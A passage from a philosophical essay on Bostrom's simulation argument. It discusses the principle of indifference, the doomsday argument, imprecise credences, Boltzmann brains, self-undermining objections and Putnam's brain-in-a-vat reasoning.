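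*Cosmic Confusions* (Norton 2010) applies this to arguments about the universe. Suppose Planck's constant, one of the basic numbers of physics, has different values in other universes, and we have no idea what they are. Or suppose we know that a random process we understand scatters the values over a very wide range. Knowing about the random process gives us good reason to bet against any particular narrow range, whereas ignorance gives us no reason to bet either way. But if we represent our ignorance by spreading probability thinly over all the values, the two cases look the same.

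The danger comes when we add the small probabilities together. Norton calls this the "inductive disjunctive fallacy", and one of his examples is Peter van Inwagen's explanation of why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen reasons that only one possible world is empty, while infinitely many contain something, so if all of them are equally probable, the probability that nothing exists is zero. He suspected a mistake but couldn't find it. Norton thinks van Inwagen turned ignorance about each world into near certainty about a large group of them. He accuses Bostrom of the same fallacy. Norton argues that we know nothing about which observer we are, and that "I am one of the simulated ones" seems well supported only because it covers so many observers.

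Norton's alternative is hard to accept in some ordinary cases. Suppose a prize is behind one of a thousand doors, and you can open either door 7 or all the others. On his view, if you are completely ignorant of where the prize is, "it is behind door 7" has as much support as "it is behind one of the other 999". Hardly anyone would be neutral about that choice. Norton could reply that we know something about how people hide prizes, so we are not completely ignorant. He insists that probabilities need some fact to justify them. The ace of hearts, for example, has a probability of 1/52 only if someone shuffles the deck and deals a card, not just because it is one of 52 cards.

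No random process determined which observers we are. Bostrom agrees, and says that his probabilities describe what we should believe, not the working of some "cosmic fortune wheel". Norton asks why, without a random process, those beliefs should take the form of probabilities at all.

### The doomsday argument

Norton's main test case is the doomsday argument, which Thomas tried to block by appealing to objective chances. Suppose that about 100 billion humans have been born so far, so your birth rank is near 100 billion, and that before taking your rank into account, you find it equally credible that 200 billion humans will ever be born and that 200 trillion will. The doomsday argument then treats your rank as if it were a random draw from all the ranks there will ever be.

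- If the total is 200 billion, the likelihood of your rank is 1 in 200 billion.
- If the total is 200 trillion, the likelihood is 1 in 200 trillion.
- The likelihood ratio is 1,000, and the prior odds were even, so the posterior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total.

You should therefore be 99.9 percent confident that half of all humans have already been born. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, the rest would be born in less than 800 years.

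The same arithmetic is uncontroversial for lotteries. If someone tosses a coin to choose between an urn with 200 numbered tickets and an urn with 200,000, and then draws ticket 100, you should be 99.9 percent confident that it came from the smaller urn. The dispute is about whether a birth rank is like a ticket. (Some rules for counting observers also cancel the shift exactly.)

Norton discusses how long a process will last, but his analysis also applies to births. The factor of 1,000 comes entirely from the two likelihoods, which were supposed to express the idea that no rank is special, whichever total is correct. Since probabilities must add up to 1, they can express that idea only if each rank is a thousand times less probable under the larger total. Norton thinks we have no evidence for that difference. In his system, each rank has the same neutral support under both totals, so the factor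 disappears.

He also gives a simpler version, in which we learn only that the total is at least 100 billion. Both hypotheses entail this. He proposes that if we are neutral between two hypotheses, we should stay neutral after learning something that both entail. If so, our birth rank gives us no reason to expect an early end.

His treatment of the exact rank, or exact age, has a stranger consequence. He argues that because we don't know whether to measure humanity's progress in years, births or something else, our conclusion should not depend on the choice. It follows that every finite stretch of the future gets equal support. "Humanity will end in the next century" has as much support as "humanity will end in the next million years", even though the next million years include the next century.

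Norton also argues that a full Bayesian analysis cannot work, because the answer should be the same in days as in years, and he mistakenly thinks the only distribution that meets this requirement has an infinite total. Under the rule behind the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version of the argument, the chance that a process lasts more than *k* times its present age is 1/*k*, so it has a 50 percent chance of lasting more than twice its present age. This rule gives the same answer in any units, and its probabilities add up to 1. The more basic objection remains that nothing justifies treating our rank as a random draw.

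### A committee of probabilities

Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, accepts much of Norton's diagnosis but wants to keep Bayes' rule. He asks how confident we are that Shakespeare's *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. If 20,000 different lengths seem equally plausible, the principle of indifference gives this length a probability of 1/20,000. We would also give a tiny credence to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. Yet only the second claim would astonish us if we learned it was true.

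This example is weaker than it looks, because the number on a winning lottery ticket surprises nobody either, even though it had a tiny, well-defined probability. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* has a better example, which compares three urns. The first contains fifty black marbles and fifty white, the second contains black and white marbles in an unknown ratio, and the third contains marbles of unknown colours. For the first urn, a credence of 1/2 in drawing black is clearly right. For the third, indifference gives 1/2 if the options are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English. It seems odd to hold equally precise credences about all three urns.

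An imprecise credence represents a state of belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Benétreau-Dupin uses the philosopher James Joyce's analogy of a committee. Each member has precise credences and updates them by Bayes' rule, and your opinion is whatever they all agree on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard updating rule also removes any member who gave the evidence a probability of zero. Every member says 1/2 for the first urn, but they disagree about the second, and their credences might cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

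Benétreau-Dupin applies this to the doomsday argument with a committee of infinitely many members, some of whom expect enormous totals. After learning their birth rank, the members still don't agree on any forecast of how many humans there will be. However, this removes only the forecast, because each member still updates in the way that Norton rejects. Suppose the members' odds on the smaller of our two totals range from 1 to 1,000 up to 1,000 to 1. Learning their birth rank multiplies each member's odds by 1,000, so their credences move from between 0.1 and 99.9 percent to between 50 and 99.9999 percent. The committee now agrees that the smaller total is at least as probable as the larger. To prevent such agreement, the committee needs members with more and more extreme odds, without limit.

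Including such members makes it hard to learn anything. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) uses the example of a coin of unknown bias. Each member averages an initial guess at the probability of heads with the observed frequency, counting the guess as if it were some number of earlier tosses. Suppose the coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000. Members who count their guess as ten tosses will now all put the probability of heads at about 89 to 90 percent, whatever they guessed. But a member who guessed 1 percent and counts that guess as ten million tosses will still put it at about 1 percent. If the committee includes every possible degree of stubbornness, its range of probabilities never narrows, however often we toss the coin. Philosophers call this "belief inertia".

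We can exclude the probability functions that barely change in response to evidence, but then we have to decide how much change is enough. Vallinder argues that this choice is largely subjective, so imprecise credences lose much of their advantage over precise ones. Bradley replies that being unable to learn is the correct response to complete ignorance, and that we are almost never completely ignorant.

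Inertia is also less of a drawback for the simulation hypothesis than for coins. If our experiences are equally likely whether or not we are simulated, they won't change a precise credence either. Inertia would matter more for questions that evidence could eventually help answer, such as whether civilisations like ours tend to survive.

### The case for a definite number

The most practical reason to have precise credences is that we have to act. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if some claim is true. Someone with a credence of 40 percent will buy it for less than 40p and sell it for more. Someone whose credences range from 10 to 80 percent will buy below 10p and sell above 80p, but may do neither at prices in between.

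There is a well-known proof that anyone whose credences are not precise probabilities will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. As Bradley explains, the proof assumes that anyone who refuses one side of a bet must take the other. Without that assumption, people with imprecise credences can avoid a sure loss.

People whose credence is a range may still miss a sure gain. Suppose one bet costs you £10 if a claim is true and wins you £15 if it is false, and a second wins you £15 if the claim is true and costs you £10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees you £5. Anyone with a precise credence will want at least one of them. But at a credence of 80 percent the first bet loses £5 on average, and at 10 percent the second loses £7.50. Someone whose range covers both figures might therefore refuse each bet in turn and miss the guaranteed £5. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*,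 Chandler responds to an argument of this kind by Adam Elga, who also proposed the case of Dr. Evil, and denies that it shows credences must be precise.

Benétreau-Dupin lists several rules for choosing with imprecise credences. One picks the option with the best worst case. Another prefers an option only if its worst case is better than the other option's best case, which often means having no preference. His claim that imprecise credences can match Norton's neutrality relies on this second rule, and he admits that it is often too demanding to be useful. So the difficulty about action is real, but it doesn't show which number to use. Someone whose credence is 30 percent would take only the first of Elga's bets, and someone whose credence is 70 percent would take only the second. Neither turns down both bets, so the need to act gives neither a reason to think the evidence supports their figure.

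Symmetry arguments are meant to supply that reason. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) defends the principle of indifference by arguing that if we swap the names of two possibilities and nothing else changes, their probabilities shouldn't change either. It nevertheless denies that the principle is a required part of inductive logic. The physicist E. T. Jaynes hoped that symmetries would also solve Bertrand's paradoxes.

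Symmetry sometimes determines a probability. Suppose a glass contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our credence evenly over that ratio, the probability that there is more wine than water is 1/3. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of wine to water, the probability is 2/3. But swapping the words "wine" and "water" leaves the description of the problem unchanged, so the probability must be 1/2. As Norton points out, however, infinitely many distributions have this symmetry, and other simple problems have several symmetries that conflict.

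Demanding too much symmetry also prevents learning. If every possible sequence of ten coin tosses is equally probable, then after nine heads in a row the probability of heads on the tenth toss is still 1/2.

Bradley distinguishes between knowing that two possibilities are symmetrical and merely not knowing of any difference. We know that the urn with fifty marbles of each colour is symmetrical, so every member of the committee should assign black a probability of 1/2. For the urn with an unknown ratio, we only lack a reason to favour either colour, so only the committee *as a whole* needs to be even-handed. If one member is 80 percent confident of black, another should be 80 percent confident of white. This seems the best way to reconcile the two sides, because it allows precise credences where we know of a symmetry and doesn't require them elsewhere.

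### Two possibilities or three?

Bostrom's suggestion that we divide our credence evenly among his three possibilities depends on the weaker kind of symmetry. We have trouble deciding between early extinction, lack of interest and being simulated, but we don't know that they are alike in any way that would make them equally probable.

Kipping instead assigns equal probability to somebody running simulations of conscious beings and to nobody doing so. He thinks popular claims that we are almost certainly simulated assume that somebody runs such simulations, when we should be uncertain about this.

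His only evidence is that we are thinking beings in some sort of reality. This is certain under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and each hypothesis keeps its probability of 1/2. He averages over the two. If nobody runs simulations, we are certainly unsimulated. If somebody does, and there are *N* simulated worlds and one unsimulated world, the probability that we are in the unsimulated one is 1/(*N* + 1). The probability that we are unsimulated is therefore 1/2 + 1/(2(*N* + 1)), or 50.05 percent with 999 simulated worlds.

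Kipping also repeats the calculation using the fact that we have not yet created such simulations. If each world that runs simulations runs 100 of them, and simulations are nested many levels deep, the probability that we are unsimulated is about 50.25 percent. This version assumes that if anyone runs simulations, the unsimulated world has already done so. It leaves out the possibility that we live in the unsimulated world and it hasn't run any yet, but adding one world to so many would hardly change the result.

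The averaging is a sound way to allow for uncertainty about whether simulations exist. But nearly all of the 50 percent comes from the even prior, and other even divisions give different answers:

| What we divide evenly | Credence that we are simulated |
|---|---|
| Whether anybody runs simulations | just under 50% |
| Bostrom's three possibilities | about 33% |
| Whether civilisations become posthuman, then whether those that do run simulations | about 25% |

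This is the problem of Keynes's traveller again, because Kipping merges Bostrom's first two possibilities, just as Keynes merged Ireland and Great Britain. He accepts that someone could call his even prior too generous to the hypothesis that simulations exist, because that hypothesis is more complex. Changing the prior would change his answer by almost the same amount.

A committee could include members who hold each of these views. As a group, it would have no precise credence in the simulation hypothesis, but every member could still be 99 percent confident that at least one of Bostrom's three possibilities is true. The committee could therefore still accept Bostrom's main conclusion, as long as its members accept his formula and the bland indifference principle.

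Thomas's conclusion is more vulnerable. In the earlier example of two trillion simulations, the odds that we are simulated were 2,000 to 1 if the chance that the simulations were run was one in a billion, but only 1 to 5 if it was one in ten trillion. If a committee had a member who accepted each figure, its members' probabilities that we are simulated would range from 17 percent to 99.95 percent, so they wouldn't agree that we probably are.

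### Does counting observers avoid the paradox?

Bostrom claims that his bland indifference principle is "immune to Bertrand's paradox" because it requires indifference only about which observer we are. Observers seem to come in natural units, unlike the possible sizes of a cube. Bostrom also points out that the doomsday argument needs the stronger assumption that we should reason as if we were randomly sampled from everyone who will ever live, even though we know we live in the twenty-first century. His principle applies only when we don't know which group we belong to.

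Norton, discussing a broader principle that Bostrom defends elsewhere, doubts that the units are so natural. We could be indifferent among people, minutes of experience or civilisations. For example, suppose simulators create 1,000 people for every unsimulated one, but run each for only a day, with false memories of an earlier life. Then 99.9 percent of people are simulated, but only about 3 percent of days belong to simulated people, because they have 1,000 days between them and an unsimulated life of 80 years has about 29,200.

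So the principle's answer can depend on whether we count people or days. But in Bostrom's ancestor simulations, people live as long as the originals did, so both counts give the same answer. A large enough majority of simulated people would also outweigh a difference in lifespan. If for each unsimulated person there were a billion simulated people who lived for one day, more than 99.99 percent of days would be simulated too.

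Builes thinks his version of the principle avoids the paradox because it specifies the units, which are individual observers at particular times. Emily Adlam replies in *Against Self-Location* that specifying the units doesn't show they are the right ones. A "Die Principle" that always gave every face of a die equal credence would be wrong whenever the die was weighted. We find the right division for dice by looking at the physical process that produces the result. The same is true when you wake up without knowing the time, since biological processes determined when you woke. But no process assigns you to a simulated or an unsimulated life, so Adlam thinks nothing could make one division correct.

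This is the same point as Norton's unshuffled deck, and it raises a doubt about Bostrom's analogy with undetected DNA, because heredity determines who has the sequence. But most people would match their credence to the proportion of carriers without knowing how the sequence spread, so it isn't clear that heredity justifies their credence.

Adlam also answers Bostrom's argument from betting. If several people have identical experiences, none of them can bet in a way that favours only herself, so the best bet depends on whose winnings they care about. Most Boltzmann brains, for instance, would vanish before they could collect, so we might reasonably ignore their winnings and bet that we are not Boltzmann brains. On this view, Bostrom's argument shows only that people who care equally about everyone with their experiences should bet on being simulated. This is a fair criticism of the betting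 argument, but someone who wonders whether she is simulated wants to know what is true of her, which does not depend on whose winnings she cares about.

Suppose someone learns that 999,999 of the million people with exactly her experiences are simulated. Adlam would allow her to be almost certain that she is the one who is not. Norton would have her regard "I am simulated" and "I am not simulated" as equally well supported. Both conclusions seem harder to accept than the bland principle. When people's experiences differ, Adlam thinks the proportion matters less, because each person can instead ask how compatible her own experiences are with being simulated.

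## The view that the argument undermines its own premises

Someone can accept the bland indifference principle and still object that the conclusion of the simulation argument takes away our reasons for believing its premises. The objection has four steps:

1. The argument relies on estimates of how much computing power an advanced civilisation could have, and we base those estimates on the physics and computers around us.
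2. If we are simulated, we have only ever observed the inside of a simulation. Our observations may tell us nothing about the world that contains the computer running it.
3. So anyone who comes to believe that they are simulated loses their reason for thinking that civilisations can run vast numbers of simulations.
4. Without that reason, they no longer have grounds for believing that they are simulated.

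This objection is most serious for people who conclude that we are probably simulated. Bostrom concludes only that one of three possibilities holds, but Jonathan Birch argues that a version of the objection applies to that conclusion too.

### Trusting physics but not hands

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, accuses Bostrom of doubting some of our evidence while trusting the rest, without a good reason for the difference. He thinks the simulation argument needs two claims:

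- **Good Evidence:** science supports claims about the physical limits of computation. Bostrom needs this to show that advanced civilisations could run enormous numbers of simulations.
- **Impoverished Evidence:** our evidence doesn't support any claim that bears on whether we are simulated, such as the claim that we have physically real hands. Bostrom needs this because people who have such evidence should follow it instead of a rule of indifference.

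Birch adds a third claim, which he calls Parity of Evidence, that we know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computation. This is hard to deny, since we see our hands every day and nobody has seen a planet-sized computer. But the three claims can't all be true, because if our evidence is too poor to establish that we have real hands, it is also too poor to establish what planet-sized computers could do.

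Bostrom could give up Impoverished Evidence and keep his three possibilities. But he would then have no reason to use the indifference principle, and we could dismiss the simulation hypothesis as Weatherson does. To keep his conclusion about how seriously we should take the hypothesis, he has to give up one of the other two claims instead.

### Bostrom's reply by cases

In his FAQ, Bostrom in effect does without Good Evidence, because he relies on our evidence only if we are not simulated. If we are simulated, he says, the underlying world permits simulations and contains at least one, and his third possibility is true. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computing at face value, and the original reasoning leads to the conclusion that one of the three possibilities is true.

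The first half of this reply does not hold as stated if the third possibility is that nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. As Birch points out, simulating one person might take a computer the size of a galaxy. We could then be simulated and still belong to a tiny minority of people with such experiences. Bostrom can fix this by adding "we are simulated" to his list as a fourth possibility.

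Birch replies that we can't work out from the longer list how confident to be that we are simulated. In his version of Bostrom's DNA example, you hear that 60 percent of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the real figure could be anything. Birch therefore thinks you have no reason to be at least 60 percent confident that you are a carrier.

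This is a mistake as Birch first stated it. You have learned that either the figure is 60 percent or you are a carrier. If the figure is 60 percent, indifference makes you 60 percent confident that you are a carrier, and if it isn't, you certainly are one. Your overall confidence is an average of these, so it can't be below 60 percent. Birch has accepted this but answers that it leaves out part of your evidence. The figure you heard is more likely to be accurate if you are a non-carrier, so supposing that it is accurate makes you less likely to be a carrier. In the same way, supposing that our evidence about computing is sound makes us less likely to be simulated.

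The size of this effect depends on how often simulators mislead people. Suppose there are 999 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and every unsimulated person has evidence that points to this ratio. If one simulated person in ten also has such evidence, the group with accurate evidence contains about 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. Someone who knew she was in this group should be 99 percent confident that she is simulated, instead of 99.9 percent. If only one simulated person in a thousand has accurate evidence, her confidence should be 50 percent.

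Birch's answer therefore makes a large difference only if very few simulated people have accurate evidence. Even then, it doesn't give us much reason to think we are unsimulated, because everyone the simulators mislead is simulated.

### What simulated people could know about real computers

Bostrom could instead deny Parity of Evidence by arguing that people who don't know whether they are simulated can still know the true limits of computation. Birch considers several ways to defend this claim.

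One reply is that the limits on computing are the same whatever a computer is made of. But Bostrom himself mentions that computers made of nuclear matter or plasma might be faster than ordinary ones, and the laws of physics outside a simulation might differ from those inside it.

Another response is that a real computer must be at least as powerful as any simulated computer running on it, so simulated people can work out a lower limit on the real computer's power. Birch replies that the simulators only have to make a powerful simulated computer look possible, perhaps to a single person, without running one. This seems right, particularly since our evidence about planet-sized computers comes from theory and not from using one. A simulated person could safely conclude only that somebody managed to run at least one simulation.

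A better defence starts from Elga's work on duplicates. Suppose a brain in a vat, somewhere in our world, has the same experiences as an ordinary woman. She may not know which of the two she is, but both live in the same world and have the same beliefs about it. She can therefore doubt that she has hands and still trust her beliefs about physics. Birch accepts that this could work, but only if their experiences match in the relevant respects. If she knew that bananas looked a different colour to the brain in the vat, she could no longer trust her beliefs about the colour of bananas. Similarly, if she might be simulated, she can trust her beliefs about physics only if she has a reason to think that what simulated people observe generally reflects the true laws.

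Birch thinks we have no reason to expect a simulation's physics to match the physics outside it, but ancestor simulations seem to provide one. A historian who simulated the twenty-first century with the wrong physics would probably get the history wrong. We can only guess that simulators want accurate history, and we can't check this from inside a simulation. But Bostrom already makes the same guess when he supposes that civilisations would want to simulate their ancestors, so it adds little to his assumptions.

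### Boltzmann brains

Cosmologists face a similar problem with Boltzmann brains, the randomly formed brains that Thomas sets aside. They are named after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained that disorder tends to increase because disordered arrangements of matter far outnumber ordered ones. But random motion occasionally produces order, and he suggested that everything we see might be the result of such a fluctuation in an immensely old universe. In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out that a much smaller fluctuation would be enough to produce physicists. A still smaller one would produce a single brain in empty space.

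Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, explains why some modern theories predict these brains. In the leading cosmological model, space will expand until it is almost empty, but the energy of empty space will keep it very slightly above absolute zero. If this temperature causes random fluctuations and the universe lasts long enough, brains will eventually form.

Carroll estimates that Boltzmann brains form at a rate of about e to the power of −10⁶⁶, which is so small that it makes no difference whether we measure it per second or per billion years. A universe that lasted only as long as ours has so far would almost certainly contain none, but one that lasted for e to the power of 10¹²² seconds would contain roughly e to the power of 10¹²² of them. His most generous estimate of the number of ordinary observers, which allows for large numbers of simulated people, is 10¹²⁴. He argues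 that our universe may never produce any Boltzmann brains, because the energy of empty space is not enough by itself to guarantee them.

We can't rule out being the product of a fluctuation just by looking around. Larger fluctuations produce people with arms and legs, and telescopes that detect the radiation we attribute to the Big Bang. In a universe of this kind, these people vastly outnumber ordinary people with the same experiences. Looking again a second later doesn't help, because most people who remember doing so would also have just come into existence with that memory.

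Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, argues that if the existence of many simulated people is a reason to think that I am simulated, a similar argument shows that I am a "freak observer", formed by a random fluctuation. The two conclusions conflict, and Crawford rejects the reasoning behind both. In his view, evidence that simulated people or freak observers exist is no reason to think that I am one of them.

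On his website, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom suggests that we could instead keep the reasoning and reject the cosmological theories on which Boltzmann brains are the majority. He says cosmologists now mostly use the problem this way. However, a critic could treat simulations the same way and reject any forecast on which most people like us are simulated. That would amount to accepting that there are sim blockers. Bostrom needs to explain why we should rule out a majority of Boltzmann brains but not a majority of simulated people.

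### A belief can be unstable and still be true

A possible explanation is that Boltzmann brains can't trust their own reasoning. Carroll argues that theories on which most observers are Boltzmann brains are "cognitively unstable", a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. If I believe such a theory, I should think that I am probably a random fluctuation. But then my memories of learning physics, including the evidence for the theory, are probably random too, so I can't believe the theory and also believe that I have good reasons for it.

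This doesn't show that the theory is false. Suppose a woman takes a pill and then reads on the bottle that it makes people misread labels. If she believes the label, she loses her reason for believing it. But she shouldn't conclude that the pill is harmless, or trust her eyes as much as before.

Carroll agrees that we can't be sure an unstable theory is false. He thinks we couldn't even collect evidence that made it noticeably less likely, because the evidence might be another fluctuation. He proposes giving all such theories a prior of zero, or very close to it, since it seems unreasonable to give much credence to the idea that we have no right to be confident of anything. The instability alone doesn't require this choice of prior, which he defends partly on pragmatic grounds. A drawback is that we would have to reject a theory about the very distant future no matter how well it fitted everything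 we observe.

Peter Godfrey-Smith also doubts that instability should restore our confidence. In *Reality+*, Chalmers follows Carroll in saying that once we reject the physics behind Boltzmann brains, the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains becomes extremely improbable again. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, replies that we now have a new reason for doubt and can't just return to our earlier confidence. If Boltzmann brains are physically likely, many of them will go through Carroll's argument and wrongly feel reassured.

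In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) answer the sceptical argument without relying on instability. They divide the argument into two steps. The first concludes from science that Boltzmann brains are the majority, and the second uses indifference to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains. Carroll rejects the science. Dogramaci (2020) had already argued that we should accept the science and reject the indifference, but he relied partly on instability, an idea other philosophers have criticised.

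The new argument uses Bayes' rule. A Boltzmann brain could have any experience, and most possible experiences are a meaningless jumble. Ordinary people's experiences have to be reasonably coherent, so coherent experiences like ours are more likely for an ordinary person than for a Boltzmann brain. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that she is a Boltzmann brain, and coherent experiences are a thousand times rarer among Boltzmann brains than among ordinary people. Her odds fall to 1 to 1,000,000, even if those experiences convince her that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains.

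Her experiences support the theory, and the theory taken alone makes it more likely that she is a Boltzmann brain. Her experiences need not make that more likely, though, because support does not always carry over from one claim to the next. For example, learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it more likely that it landed on 3 or 4. But if it landed on 1 or 2, it cannot have landed on 3 or 4.

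Another approach is to deny that Boltzmann brains have experiences like ours. In *Lessons from the Void*, Saad argues that the threat to physics depends on philosophical assumptions that we can reject. One is that a brain's experiences depend only on what happens inside it. If they also depend on its surroundings, a brain in empty space could be physically identical to yours without sharing your experiences.

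The argument from coherence is much less useful against the simulation hypothesis, because simulators would presumably give people coherent experiences on purpose. Dogramaci and Schoenfield also assign a high prior probability to being an ordinary observer, and they reject indifference between people in the same world. Someone who accepts Bostrom's bland indifference principle would dispute both.

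### Are simulations different?

Godfrey-Smith thinks that if instability defeats the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, it defeats the simulation hypothesis too. Simulators could give us false memories, as in the film *Dark City*, where aliens regularly replace people's memories as an experiment. If we suspect that we are simulated, we should doubt our memories and background knowledge, including our assumptions about what simulators might want. Godfrey-Smith himself rejects Carroll's instability argument, so he doesn't say that the simulation hypothesis is self-undermining. He claims only that Chalmers can't accept the argument against the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and reject it against the simulation hypothesis.

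Chalmers replies that the cases differ. He thinks simulated tables are real tables, so most of our beliefs would be true in a full simulation, and a person can suspect that she is simulated without doubting her memories or scientific beliefs. Replying in *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) agrees that this is possible, but asks why she should trust memories controlled by hidden agents with unknown motives.

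Chalmers's reply protects everyday beliefs better than it protects the simulation argument. The argument depends on what computers can do in the world that runs the simulations, and true beliefs about our own world need not apply there. Chalmers makes a similar point in reply to the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggests that simulators might give us fake laws of physics. He thinks we would still have true beliefs about the laws of our own world and just would not know the laws outside it. But then we also would not know how many simulations the outside world can run, which is the problem Birch raised.

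Schwitzgebel questions whether we should expect a full simulation. A simulation might contain the entire observable universe, only one city, or just you and your room for ten minutes. It might also have started ten years ago, with fake fossils and history books already in place. He calls a simulation "epistemically catastrophic" if it is so small that many of our everyday beliefs are false. He thinks that if we are simulated, there is a substantial chance, perhaps 10 percent or perhaps 90, that we are in one of these. Anyone who says we have no idea how to estimate that chance can't be confident that the simulation is large, and so in effect agrees with him.

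Chalmers has two main answers. The first is that small simulations are harder to run than they look. If a simulation covers only New York and Chalmers remembers a long video call there with Schwitzgebel in California, something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, probably a fairly complete simulation of Schwitzgebel. The same goes for everyone else whom New Yorkers have talked to, so the simulators would soon have to simulate most of the planet.

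Simulators could avoid much of this by editing people's memories. Chalmers sets that aside as "mind control", a separate sceptical problem that could arise with or without simulations. But Bostrom mentions memory editing as one way to limit the computing power simulations need, so defenders of the simulation argument can't easily exclude it.

Chalmers also points out that even if there are a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, a thousand times as many people live in the large ones. Schwitzgebel accepts that this is a reason not to treat all simulations as equally likely, but he thinks the resources needed to run large simulations may matter more. Chalmers answers that he has already allowed for this by supposing that small simulations are a million times as common.

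That allowance may be far too low. If the computing power needed depends only on how many people are simulated and for how long, simulating a billion people for 50 years takes as much as about five million billion five-minute simulations of one person. Simulators who used just a thousandth of their computing power on five-minute simulations would create thousands of times as many people in them as in the large ones. They could even copy the memories from people in a large simulation. Chalmers could reply that simulators would have little reason to run the short simulations, since large ones have much clearer scientific uses. He is only tentatively confident that a simulation would be large, and allows at least a one in ten chance that it would be small.

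How much this damages the case for the simulation hypothesis depends on how strongly we believe the hypothesis. Someone who is 25 percent confident that we are simulated, and assigns a tenth of that to small simulations, is 2.5 percent confident that we are in a small one, which is no reason to abandon science. Someone who is 99.99 percent confident that we are simulated, and thinks small simulations are as likely as large ones, must accept a roughly even chance that much of what they believe about the world is false.

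### Starting from the assumption that we are unsimulated

Thomas designed his argument partly to avoid these objections, which he thinks succeed against anyone who starts from the premise that most people are simulated. His own premise is only about how many simulated people we should expect *if we are unsimulated*.

Concluding that we are probably simulated doesn't weaken a premise of this kind. Someone who suspects that a thermometer reading 30 degrees is broken can still be sure that, if it works, the temperature is 30 degrees. Thomas's reference class also helps with Birch's worry about misleading simulations, because anyone whose world appears to have laws quite different from ours doesn't count towards the ratio.

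Thomas still faces a difficulty about which facts to use in defining the reference class. If we are unsimulated, we seem to know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and almost entirely lifeless. Most simulated worlds would merely appear that way, because simulating the inhabited part and faking the rest takes less computing power. If the reference class is limited to people whose universe really is vast and lifeless, it will contain relatively few simulated people. If it isn't, he has to take into account our additional evidence that we are unsimulated.

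One solution is to say that our evidence is only that the universe *appears* vast and lifeless. Thomas would rather not rely on this, because he prefers externalism about evidence. He suggests instead that his argument may prevent us from knowing how large the universe is. If the expected ratio is high, appearances like ours are mostly found in simulations, so they make it unlikely that our universe is vast. He admits that he has no compelling argument that this improbability is enough to take away our knowledge.

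The suggestion has the odd result that we would lose some of our ordinary knowledge of astronomy because of an argument based on ordinary science. But the argument would not undermine itself, because Thomas relies on science only to say what the world would be like if we were not in a simulation.

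## The view that logic or physics proves we are not simulated

The disputes so far have been about how likely it is that we are simulated, but some philosophers and physicists think it is impossible. If they are right, we could learn nothing about our own situation by counting simulated people.

### Putnam and the word "vat"

Putnam (1981), in *Reason, truth and history*, imagines an ant that crawls across sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw him. Putnam concludes that the line does not represent Churchill, so resemblance is not enough to make one thing refer to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* gives a similar example of a Martian on a planet without trees, who sees a blob of paint and forms a mental image exactly like our image of a tree. The image is not of a tree,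 because it has no causal connection to trees, not even an indirect one through a visitor from Earth.

Putnam then imagines that every conscious being has always been a brain in a vat, tended by machinery that came into existence by chance. His argument that we are not in this situation goes roughly as follows:

1. A word can refer to something only if the speaker has a suitable causal connection to it.
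2. Lifelong brains in a vat have no such connection to real vats. Their word "vat" refers, at most, to whatever in the machinery gives them experiences of vats.
3. So when they say "I am a brain in a vat", they are not describing their real situation, and what they say is false.
4. The sentence is also false when someone outside a vat says it.
5. So the sentence is false whoever says it, and I am not a brain in a vat.

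The argument depends on the claim about causal connections, which is fairly modest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* points out that the claim states only a necessary condition for reference. Even philosophers such as John Searle, who deny that meaning depends on our surroundings, seem to accept it.

The last step is more doubtful. Suppose I conclude that the sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true. If I live outside a vat, the sentence means that I am not in one. If I live inside a vat, it means something like "I am not a brain in one of the vats in my simulated world". Putnam has shown that the sentence is true in both cases, but not which case I am in.

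A defender could answer that I know that by "vat" I mean vats. But a brain in a vat could say the same in its own language. Many critics have concluded that if Putnam were right, we could not know what our own words mean. In *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Ludwig (1992) denies that the causal theory has this consequence, though he finds a different problem in Putnam's argument for it.

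The argument also does not apply to people who entered a vat recently. If scientists put a woman's brain in a vat last night, her word "vat" still refers to the real vats in the world she grew up in, so "I am a brain in a vat" is true when she says it. In an interview with Nautilus, Chalmers raises a similar case in which he has lived most of his life outside a simulation, but simulators have recently moved him into a temporary copy of his world.

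Putnam's argument is even weaker against the simulation hypothesis. The brains in his example have no connection to real vats because their machinery arose by chance. But people who run an ancestor simulation copy real history, including its languages, so a simulated person's word "vat" would come from people who had seen real vats. The word "computer" causes even less difficulty, because a simulated laptop really does compute. Simulated people would therefore have plenty of contact with real computers, and could truly say that they live in a computer simulation.

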